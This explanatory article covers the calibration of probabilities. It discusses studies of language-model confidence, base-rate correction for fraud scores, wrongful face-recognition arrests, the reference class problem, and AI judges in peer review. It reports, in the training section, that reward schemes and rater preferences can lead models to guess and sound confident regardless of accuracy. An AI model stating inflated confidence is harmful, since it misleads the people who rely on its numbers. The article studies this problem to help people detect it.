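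*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were overconfident, stating 88% confidence and being right 79% of the time. But while they were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, they were mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

To study difficulty by itself, the researchers designed a task whose difficulty they could set exactly. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. On average, the models stated a 34% chance of being within one year, when the real figure was 10%, and an 81% chance of being within 20 years, when the real figure was 92%. The models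 lowered their confidence as the task got harder, but by 46 points, while the real probability fell by 82.

Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Some of it may be a statistical by-product, because stated probabilities that follow difficulty only loosely will stay near the middle while actual success rates move towards the extremes. The effect was much weaker in the five models that worked through a problem before answering. On the life-expectancy task, their stated confidence was 53.5% and their accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the other six.

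Averages are a poor guide to the most damaging errors, which are wrong answers given with high confidence. In the buried-evidence part of the *Clean Scores* test, six models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents three times each, with the useful documents mixed in among irrelevant ones. Of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more. The original grader rejected some correct answers, and under a provisional regrading the share falls to about 50%.

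Neither share shows by itself that the models were badly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 100 answers a confidence of 90% still gets ten wrong, all at that high confidence. A reliability table is more informative. With only the useful documents present, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more, so a reader could hardly use its numbers to spot the 17% that were wrong. Fable 5's numbers were of some use. With the irrelevant documents added, 89% of its answers at 90 or above were right, 65% of those in the 80s, and only one of the six below 60.

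The rate of confident errors also depends on which answers it is a share of. The 120 errors were 72% of the wrong answers with a stated confidence but about 16% of all answers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports confident errors as a share of all answers for recent models asked to name the person who had written a given text. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the wrong person with a confidence of at least 80% in 0.3% of its answers. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, 3.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

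### Whether a model can judge its own limits

A system's probabilities can be right on average without reflecting anything particular to that system. A chatbot might give "80%" because the question looks like one that language models usually get right.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether models can judge their own limits, using 20 models and six sets of questions on facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model to say yes or no to whether it could answer a question, often without a helpful passage that came with it. They then compared pairs of models on the questions where one said yes and the other no. If models could judge their own limits, the one that said yes should have done better on those questions. On general-knowledge questions, the correlation between saying yes and doing better was 0.037,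 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This small advantage disappeared when they compared only models that were about equally good overall.

For factual questions, the models largely agreed on which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they reported being able to answer. The exception was a set of mathematics problems, where some models seemed able to identify the ones they could solve. The researchers found that these models were often solving the problem first and then reporting whether they had succeeded.

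Moran and Whiting also asked selected models the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yeses as a score. In six of seven comparisons, the average vote of all the models predicted whether a model would be right better than that model's own score did. The result applies to yes-or-no judgements made before answering, and most of the 20 models are no longer recent. Stated confidence can still be useful, since a shared estimate of difficulty can separate easy questions from hard ones. But a chatbot's confidence may be a poor guide to weaknesses peculiar to that chatbot, and asking a second model would be about as informative.

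### Why training can produce overconfidence

Developers train many current models by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by writing "I don't know". Many benchmarks score answers the same way, so a developer who aims for a high benchmark score also favours guessing. And if the reward ignores the stated confidence, an accurate number earns no more than an inflated one.

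A different reward can change this. Xi and colleagues describe earlier work that adds a Brier term to the reward. The term subtracts (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected penalty is smallest when p equals the model's true chance of being right.

Developers also use people's ratings of answers in later training. Michael and colleagues suggest that if raters prefer a confident tone, the model learns to sound confident whether or not it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which showed that training on human feedback made the model's calibration worse. In earlier work, they found that chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as a user's.

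Retraining greatly reduced overconfidence in the Qwen model, however, and a comparison of two OpenAI models also suggests that it can be reduced. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) reports a calibration gap on one task of 60 points for GPT-4o, from 2024, and one point for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study cannot show which change in training was responsible.

### Where the studies disagree

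Lee gave six models three short exam answers whose style misleads about the writer's age, and asked them to match the answers to a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. Their results ranged from strong underconfidence to extreme overconfidence. The table compares some of these results with those of the other studies.

| Model | Task | Average stated | Right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
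| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Settling open conjectures | 62% | 10% | Khaitan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Questions on financial documents | 98.5% | 83% | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Matching exam answers to writers | 64% | 63% | Lee |
| DeepSeek V4 | Matching exam answers to writers | 88% | 23% | Lee |
| Claude Fable 5 | Questions on financial documents | 92% | 89% | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
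| Claude Fable 5 | Matching exam answers to writers | 67% | 94% | Lee |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Naming the author of a text | 17% | 27% | Desai and colleagues |

GPT-5.6 Sol is badly overconfident in two rows and looks almost perfectly calibrated in another. The good result is misleading, because over all the versions of the matching task that Lee ran, the model's confidence had no detectable relation to whether it was right. The same was true of DeepSeek V4, and three of the other models tended to be slightly more confident when they were wrong. Only Fable 5's confidence rose with its accuracy, and only weakly. Lee's study used three texts, so it can show that a model may look well calibrated when its confidence is uninformative, but not how often this happens.

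The hard-easy effect explains some of the differences. Fable 5 was underconfident when it found the matching task easy, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was most overconfident on the hardest task in the table. But the effect does not explain Fable 5.2, which got most of the authors wrong and was still underconfident. Several recent Claude models also tend to be underconfident, including Opus 4.6 in the 15-model comparison, but an older one, Claude Haiku 3, stated 80% confidence on the life-expectancy task and got 53% right. So you can't tell whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident from the company that made it.

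Underconfident numbers can be very informative. Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers about authors, and 87% of those were right. The remaining answers must have been right only about 7% of the time. A reader who ignored every answer with a confidence below 50% could have discarded many correct names. The group at 25% or more also includes answers with much higher confidence, so the 87% is not the accuracy of answers stated at exactly 25%.

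Readers will rarely find published calibration results for the model they use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at recent technical reports from nine model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found no calibration results, though their review was a quick illustration and may have missed some. An insurer that wants its handlers to ask a chatbot about policy terms would do better to run its own test. It could collect 100 of the handlers' questions, have staff look up the answers, and compare them with the chatbot's answers and stated probabilities. If the chatbot said about 90% every time and was right on 90 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 83% to 94%. The insurer would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the prompt or the policies.

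## Adjusting for base rates and for the single case

An insurer that has just bought a fraud tool has no record of its own to check the scores against, only the software company's test results. Those results can be correct and still mislead, because the company may have tested the tool on a different mix of claims.

Suppose the company tested the tool on 1,000 old claims, half of them fraudulent. Developers often balance a test set like this, since 1,000 ordinary claims would include only about 20 frauds. Nine in ten of the claims that scored 90% were fraudulent, so the tool was calibrated on that set. At the insurer, where 2% of claims are fraudulent, a claim with the same score has only about a 16% chance of being fraudulent.

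### The correction in odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A probability of 90% gives odds of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

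The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is the score of 90%. In the test, the odds of fraud were 1 to 1 for a claim picked at random and 9 to 1 for a claim with this score, so the likelihood ratio is 9. At the insurer, the odds before anyone sees the score are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49:

odds of fraud = 1/49 × 9 = 9/49

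probability of fraud = 9 ÷ (9 + 49) = 15.5%

The same steps work for any score and any base rate.

| Score in the balanced test | Chance of fraud if the base rate is 2% | Chance of fraud if the base rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 10% |
| 80% | 8% | 31% |
| 90% | 16% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% | 92% |

At a base rate of 2%, a claim needs a score of 98% before fraud is as likely as not.

Most people find the correction easier to follow in whole numbers of claims. Suppose 36% of the fraudulent claims in the test and 4% of the honest ones scored 90%.

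| | Test set | Insurer's year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 500 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims scoring 90% | 180 | 72 |
| Honest claims | 500 | 9,800 |
| Honest claims scoring 90% | 20 | 392 |
| Share of the 90% claims that are fraudulent | 180 of 200 (90%) | 72 of 464 (16%) |

The tool scores each kind of claim exactly as it did in the test, but the insurer has far more honest claims for it to make mistakes on. A score of 90% is still useful, because a claim with that score is nearly eight times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim. An investigator who opened those 464 files would find 72 of the year's 200 frauds.

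### When the correction fails

The calculation assumes that fraudulent and honest claims each receive a score of 90% as often at the insurer as they did in the test. But the company might have filled its test set with honest claims that investigators had cleared quickly, while the insurer also receives honest claims with lost receipts and muddled dates. If 8% of the insurer's honest claims score 90%, instead of 4%, the chance that a claim with that score is fraudulent drops from 16% to 8%. A flood that delays everyone's paperwork could also lower that chance, as could criminals who learn to avoid the details that raise the score.

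The base rate is often uncertain too. If the insurer's true rate of fraud is 1%, a score of 90% means an 8% chance of fraud. If the true rate is 4%, the same score means a 27% chance.

A careful handler can also count the same evidence twice. The stolen-car claim came in nine days late, and 15% of late theft reports are fraudulent. Starting from 15% and applying the likelihood ratio of 9 gives 61%. But if the tool has already raised the score because of the delay, 61% is too high because the delay has been counted twice. To start from 15%, the insurer would need a likelihood ratio measured only among late theft reports.

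An insurer with enough closed claims of its own can skip the formula and use a reliability table instead.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

In the insurer's year, 392 honest claims score 90%. They are 4% of all honest claims but 84% of the claims with that score. So an honest claim has a 4% probability of scoring 90%, while a claim that scores 90% has an 84% probability of being honest. Statisticians call confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy, because a prosecutor who does so can make a weak case look overwhelming.

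Teachers can make the same mistake with software that flags AI-written essays. A hypothetical detector flags 90% of essays written by AI and wrongly flags 2% of those written by students. The table applies these rates to 10,000 essays.

| | 10% written by AI | 1% written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Student-written essays flagged | 180 of 9,000 | 198 of 9,900 |
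| Share of flagged essays that AI wrote | 83% | 31% |

A company could truthfully advertise that its detector clears 98% of honest students. But a teacher who concluded from this that a flagged student was 98% likely to have cheated would be wrong in both columns, and in the second column most of the flagged students would be innocent. Running the detector again would not help much, because a student whose plain, regular style triggered it once will probably trigger it again.

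Teachers rarely know the base rate for their own class. If AI wrote half of the essays, 98% of the flagged ones would be AI-written, but the same flag could justify a very different conclusion in a school with a different base rate. The 2% false positive rate could also be wrong for a class, for example if the company tested the detector on native speakers and the students are still learning the language.

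The problem is most severe for very rare events. Lungu and Johnson, two University of Virginia researchers, recount in Salon how a school surveillance system in Baltimore mistook a 17-year-old's bag of Doritos for a gun in October 2025, and how police handcuffed and searched him. Suppose such a system never misses a gun and raises a false alarm for only one harmless object in 100,000. If one object in a million is a gun, the system will raise about ten false alarms for every gun it detects.

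### A search through a million photographs

A face search compares one picture with every photograph in a database, so even a tiny error rate can produce many wrong matches. Suppose a program flags one in 10,000 photographs of strangers and flags the right person 95% of the time. In a database of a million people that includes the culprit, it will flag about 100 strangers and, most likely, the culprit. A flagged person therefore has about a 99% chance of being innocent, even though the program flags only 0.01% of innocent people.

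If there is an even chance that the culprit is in the database, the chance that a given match is right falls to about 0.5%. A program that flagged one stranger in a million would do much better, but a bigger database would cancel the gain. A Florida police database held over 38.5 million images by 2022, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). At one false match per million images, a search of it would still turn up 38 or 39 strangers.

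According to the complaint, which gives one side's account, a search of that database for a man on a restaurant's surveillance footage led a police sergeant to report "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The investigating officer copied the figure into the arrest warrant application. The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man. As the complaint points out, if the suspect is not in the database, every candidate the program returns is wrong.

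The restaurant's manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was 100% sure. Her identification largely repeated the evidence from the program's match, because the program had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man on the footage, and the police had chosen the other five photographs for their resemblance to Dillon.

Suppose the manager would pick the real culprit 80% of the time, and would pick an innocent suspect whom the police had found by ordinary means 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then eight, so her choice would multiply the odds of guilt by eight and raise a 1% chance of guilt to about 7%. But if she would pick an innocent look-alike 60% of the time, her choice would multiply the odds by only 1.33 and raise the 1% chance to about 1.3%.

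Evidence unrelated to Dillon's appearance would have counted for more. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the day of the incident, and the manager had described the man as a regular customer. The complaint alleges that the officer left both facts out of the application. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The ACLU of Florida counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match. In more than half, a witness had picked the look-alike from a set of photographs. The count can't give an error rate because it leaves out the searches that led police to the right person. The complaint also alleges that the sheriff's office that runs the Florida database does not audit the accuracy of its searches, which number more than 8,000 a month.

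### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In the spring of 2025, a woman used stolen identities and forged ID cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a forged card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the internet. The search led to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, CNN).

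West Fargo police shared the result with detectives in Fargo, who wrongly assumed that their colleagues had also searched with surveillance pictures of the thief. Fargo's police chief acknowledged the mistake in March 2026. He explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that the photograph on a fake card need not show the person who uses it. Even a correct match would therefore have shown only that the card carried a picture of Lipps. To treat her as the thief, the detectives needed the match to be correct and the picture to show the person who used the card. If each had an even chance independently of the other, the chance of both would be 25%.

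A judge signed a warrant on 1 July 2025, and officers arrested Lipps two weeks later. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before being moved to North Dakota, where her lawyer obtained bank records indicating she was in Tennessee during the thefts. The detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges on 23 December, and she left jail the next day after more than five months. Court records cited in Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* indicate that part of her detention in Tennessee involved unrelated probation violations.

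The two police departments drew different conclusions from the same lead. West Fargo police told MPR News they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. The Fargo police chief said his detectives had also taken investigative steps without AI, though Sottile could not establish what other evidence tied Lipps to the crimes.

Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. In their answer, summarised in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the defendants deny breaking the law and say investigators did not rely on facial recognition alone. They also acknowledge the department had no written policy on the technology and gave no training in its use. The city has since asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton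 resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### One claim, many groups

A handler who corrects for the base rate must still choose which one to use. For the stolen car, it could be the 15% for late theft reports or the 1% for long-standing customers. This is the reference class problem from the opening section.

Dawid illustrates it with a student called Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his risk of failing from his results in other subjects or from other students' results in statistics. Both seem reasonable, and they will usually differ. Suppose Karl fails 10% of his exams, 40% of students fail statistics, and the failure rate over all students and exams is 20%. The odds are 1/9 for Karl, 2/3 for statistics and 1/4 overall. If being Karl and being a statistics exam each change the overall odds by a fixed factor, the two factors are 4/9 and 8/3:

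1/4 × 4/9 × 8/3 = 8/27, or a probability of about 23%

This uses both facts, but it has to assume that the factors multiply. If Karl is good at essays and bad at numbers, 23% is too low.

Adding more facts about a person doesn't settle the matter either, because each fact shrinks the group of people they can be compared with. Dawid considers the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year. Many people share Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but only Sam fits a full description of him. Cen and colleagues suggest that a hiring tool might give a chemistry graduate a low score because the only other chemistry graduate at the company did badly.

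Members of a group can also have very different risks from the group's overall rate. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015), by Imrey and Dawid, defines a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks. If a program that assesses prisoners reports a 26% risk of violence for a group, every prisoner in it might have a 26% risk, or 26 in every 100 might be certain to commit violence and the rest certain not to. In either case, a later count would find that about 26 in every 100 had committed violence.

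Buchholz (2023) argues in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* that deep neural networks, which can take in many details of a case, overcome some instances of the problem. But a network still has to learn from past cases which differences matter, and two networks can learn different answers.

### Equally accurate tools, different answers

Models that perform equally well can give different probabilities for the same case, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the insurer compares two simple tools. Tool A bases its probability only on whether the customer reported late, and tool B only on whether the customer is new.

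| Type of claim | Claims | Fraudulent | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late report, new customer | 100 | 35 (35%) | 15% | 15% |
| Late report, established customer | 300 | 25 (8%) | 15% | 1.5% |
| Prompt report, new customer | 300 | 25 (8%) | 1.5% | 15% |
| Prompt report, established customer | 9,300 | 115 (1.2%) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Each tool gives 15% to 400 claims, 60 of them fraudulent, and about 1.5% to the other 9,600, 140 of them fraudulent. Both tools are calibrated, and they have the same Brier score and AUROC. Yet the owner of the stolen car gets 15% from one tool and 1.5% from the other, so the choice of tool could decide whether an investigator calls. The tools differ this way on 600 claims a year.

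These two tools disagree because they use different facts, but Höltgen notes that models can disagree even when they use the same facts, are trained on the same data and have the same average error.

Data can resolve much of this disagreement. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022), by Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, uses the fact that two different probabilities can't both be right on average for the same group. If the insurer groups together the claims that A puts at 15% and B at 1.5%, at least one tool must be off by at least half the gap, whatever the true share is. In the table the true share is about 8%, so both are off by roughly seven points.

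The insurer can then replace both figures with 8%. If a tool is wrong by an average of d over a share s of all cases, shifting its figures by d lowers its Brier score by s × d². The insurer can repeat this for other groups on which the tools disagree. The process has to end because the score can't fall below zero, and by then the tools rarely differ much.

Getting two models with Brier scores of at most 0.1 to agree within five points on 95% of cases takes roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 cases with known outcomes, ignoring constant factors. The insurer would need more than three years of claims, and fraud methods might change in the meantime. The 8% is still an average over 300 claims, of which 25 are fraudulent.

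### Whether one person has a probability

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether a number such as 8% describes the individual claim. The customer either committed fraud or did not, so anyone who knew all the facts would put the probability at 0% or 100%. A figure in between reflects what the tool, or the person using it, doesn't know.

Dawid considers two ways of giving the number a meaning. One starts from groups, which again requires choosing a reference class. The other starts with forecasts for individuals and tests them against outcomes in every subset of cases that the forecaster's information can pick out. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass all these tests, their probabilities must grow closer as cases accumulate. This narrows the range of acceptable numbers considerably, but only in the long run, and it does not fix the value for any single case.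 No method can guarantee forecasts that pass, and the probabilities also depend on the information used. Dawid denies that objective individual risks exist.

Dawid would still give a probability for a prisoner seeking parole, based on the odds at which he would bet, and would let others judge it by his forecasting record. He adds that it may be wise to use only a few simple characteristics, because more detailed forecasts are harder to get right.

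Höltgen accepts that there are no true individual probabilities but thinks this is less of a problem. On this view, Angelina Jolie was right to call 87% her own risk, provided she understood that the figure depended on a particular model. The reference class problem then becomes a practical choice of the method the user expects to be calibrated on the cases they care about.

According to Dawid, a person reading "8%" should ask what information went into it and whether anything important is missing. According to Höltgen, they should ask on which cases the method has been accurate and whether the decision at hand belongs with them. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein's result gives anyone who uses a model on many people a reason to ask whether an equally accurate model would give very different numbers and, if so, whether anyone has checked the cases where the two disagree.

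The answers matter more to a customer than to the insurer. An insurer that handles 10,000 claims a year can expect its errors to roughly average out, if the tool is calibrated among claims with similar stakes. The customer usually has only one claim. Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for when someone faces only a few grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment, and suggests more caution there, though a good past record still gives some reason to trust the number. Dawid suggests that the law could specify which characteristics an assessment should use, and notes that a person could then appeal on the ground that it left out something relevant, but would have to argue for including it.

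## Reading scores for quality and significance

The insurer can check its fraud scores because investigators eventually find out which claims were fraudulent. Some scores can't be checked this way. Suppose the insurer also uses an AI judge, a language model that scores the quality of a text, to rate the letters that handlers write to customers. If the judge gives 8 out of 10 to a letter refusing a claim, no later event will show whether the letter deserved an 8 or a 6.

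At best, such a score predicts what some group of people would say, so the phrase for unpacking a probability needs different blanks: "the average score that (people) would give (this kind of work) on (scale)". For the letter, it might read "the average score that the insurer's complaints team would give a refusal letter, from 0 to 10". A panel of customers might give the same letter a 4. How much the people in the group agree also matters. If half the complaints team would give the letter a 10 and the other half a 6, the correct average is 8, even though nobody on the team would give it an 8.

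### How far people agree

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested its peer review by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report similar results from the 2021 test, which covered 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted.

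The 23% disagreement rate looks better than the 50.6% because it is a share of all papers, most of which neither committee accepted. Two committees that each accepted 22.7% of papers by lottery would disagree on 35% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773) and reject 77% of each other's choices. The real committees did better on both measures but were closer to the lottery than to perfect agreement. The 23% is also lower because 118 papers were counted as agreements after their authors read the first reviews and withdrew them. The committees disagreed on 27% of the other 764.

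The two committees agreed least about the best work. One picked 29 papers for a talk or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were picked by both. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite conclusions.

To explain the disagreement between reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in a paper, the reviewer's general generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed generosity, shared quality accounted for about half of the variation in scores (a variance of 1.28) and personal opinion for the other half (1.27).

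Agreement would not prove the scores right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly. They compared the scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, review scores had no detectable relation to citations. Among the rejected papers that they could trace to other journals and conferences, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but not at recognising good ones. However, citations are a rough measure of influence, and a relation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high.

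### Forty-five scientists rate the criticisms

Two reviewers can give a paper the same overall score for different reasons, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, examined individual criticisms. They split the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into separate points. They then had three AI reviewers, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, write up to five criticisms of each paper. The AI reviewers could open the paper's figures, supplementary files and code.

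Next, 45 scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each criticism was correct and, if it was, rated its significance as 0, 1 or 2. For criticisms rated 1 or 2, they then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column below gives the share of criticisms that were correct, well supported and rated 2 for significance.

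| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers' criticisms were more often significant than those of the top-rated human but less often correct. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 led the top-rated human by about 12 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 20. The other two models' leads were small enough to be due to chance.

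The combined measure is a share, so it favors short reviews. The human reviews averaged nearly nine criticisms and the AI reviews about four, and a human who adds several minor remarks lowers their share. In absolute numbers, 544 ratings of the top-rated humans' criticisms passed all three tests, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. An author who wants to hear about as many real problems as possible would have done better with the top-rated human.

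The scientists also disagreed about significance. A second scientist independently rated each of 908 criticisms and gave the same answer as the first 86% of the time on correctness, 88% on evidence, and only 60% on significance. Scientists call most criticisms correct, so two who assigned labels at random, at their usual rates, would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time, not far below the observed 86%. Kim and colleagues prefer a measure designed for lopsided ratings, which gives 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

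The scientists' comments suggest why a criticism can be accurate and still misjudge what matters. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for leaving out details that others would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps such details internally and nobody expects authors to publish them. Other criticisms were wrong, such as Claude Opus 4.5's complaint that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction in detail. The scientists praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics and reading code, which one scientist admitted to rarely doing because it takes so long.

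Finally, when Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same paper from two different AI reviewers, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same thing. For two human reviewers, the figure was about 3%. Agreement among three AI reviewers is therefore weaker support for a criticism than agreement among three people.

### Why studies of AI scores disagree

Studies that compare the overall scores AI systems and people give to the same work have also found very different results. Two groups used papers from ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, generated reviews with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, tested GPT-5 and two open models on 50 papers. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Driven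 Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists*, compared three AI reviewers' scores with human experts' final decisions on 114 conference submissions, most of them written by AI. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models and nine people score 300 short answers.

| Study | AI system | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fichtl and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | Average human score | −0.01 |
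| Fichtl and colleagues | Qwen3-VL | Average human score | 0.13 |
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human scores | 0.15 |
| Tiwari | Llama 3 (8B) | Average of nine people | 0.28 |
| Tiwari | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Average of nine people | 0.34 |
| Pan and colleagues | Three AI reviewers | Accept or reject | 0.43 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | Average human score | 0.62 |

The choice of model explains part of the spread, since Fichtl and colleagues got both the highest and the lowest figure from the same 50 papers. The instructions also differed, as Fichtl and colleagues gave their models the conference's reviewing guidelines and had them write the review one part at a time, while Baumann and colleagues used a single fixed prompt. Chance matters too, because with only 50 papers the 95% interval around 0.62 runs from about 0.41 to 0.77.

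Studies also compare AI scores with different kinds of human judgment. An average of several people's scores is steadier than one person's, so it is easier to match. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found that the same AI judges, scoring one set of answers, had a correlation of 0.42 with individual raters and 0.52 with the average of three. Pan and colleagues compared scores with a yes-or-no decision instead.

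GPT-5's scores correlated with the average human scores at 0.62, while the average scores of the two NeurIPS committees correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. Allowing for the difference between conferences, GPT-5 matched the average human score about as well as a second group of people would have.

AI reviewers also give inflated scores. Human reviewers in both ICLR studies gave an average of 4.3, while the average was 6.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.8 for GPT-5, 7.3 for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for both open models. On the conference's scale, a 6 means just good enough to accept and an 8 means a good paper. GPT-5 gave the rejected papers an average of 6.4, so a 6 from GPT-5 was evidence against acceptance.

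A reader who knows about this tendency can correct for it, as with the inflated fraud scores. But Llama 4 Scout gave accepted and rejected papers the same average score, 8.0, so no correction to its scores could separate the two groups.

Baumann and colleagues also used a detector's labels to identify which of the reviews that people had submitted to the conference were written by AI. On 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the human scores separated accepted from rejected papers better than the AI scores, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.71. The people who made the decisions had read these reviews, so the result partly reflects which ones they trusted. The study also found that rewording a paper can raise its AI score without improving the science.

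### Judges that agree with each other

A company that doubts one AI judge may not be able to confirm that judge's scores by asking several others, because AI judges can agree with each other more than with people. In Baumann and colleagues' test, AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. Mukherjee and colleagues studied the pattern more closely with 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges scored each answer on three criteria. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

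| Criterion | Two people | Two AI judges | One person and one AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Invented content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Doing what the question asked | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the AI judges agreed with each other as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. Most of this gap closed on the third criterion, where a rater can check the answer against the task. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging more AI judges brought the result closer to the judges' shared view but not to people's.

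Asking the same judge again helps even less. Tiwari had each small model score every answer three times. Llama 3 gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 did so for 92%. But both models agreed poorly with the nine people, whose scores were nearly identical.

### How the scale changes the score

An 8 out of 10 ought to mean the same as 4 out of 5 or 80 out of 100. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* by having 12 graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on each scale. They could give fractional scores, so rounding was not an issue.

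The researchers measured agreement with a statistic that equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one set is consistently higher. Agreement between the students' average scores and the models' was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. On the 0–10 scale, the two averages differed by 1.2 points on a typical item, so the students could easily give a 7 or a 9 to a letter the models gave an 8.

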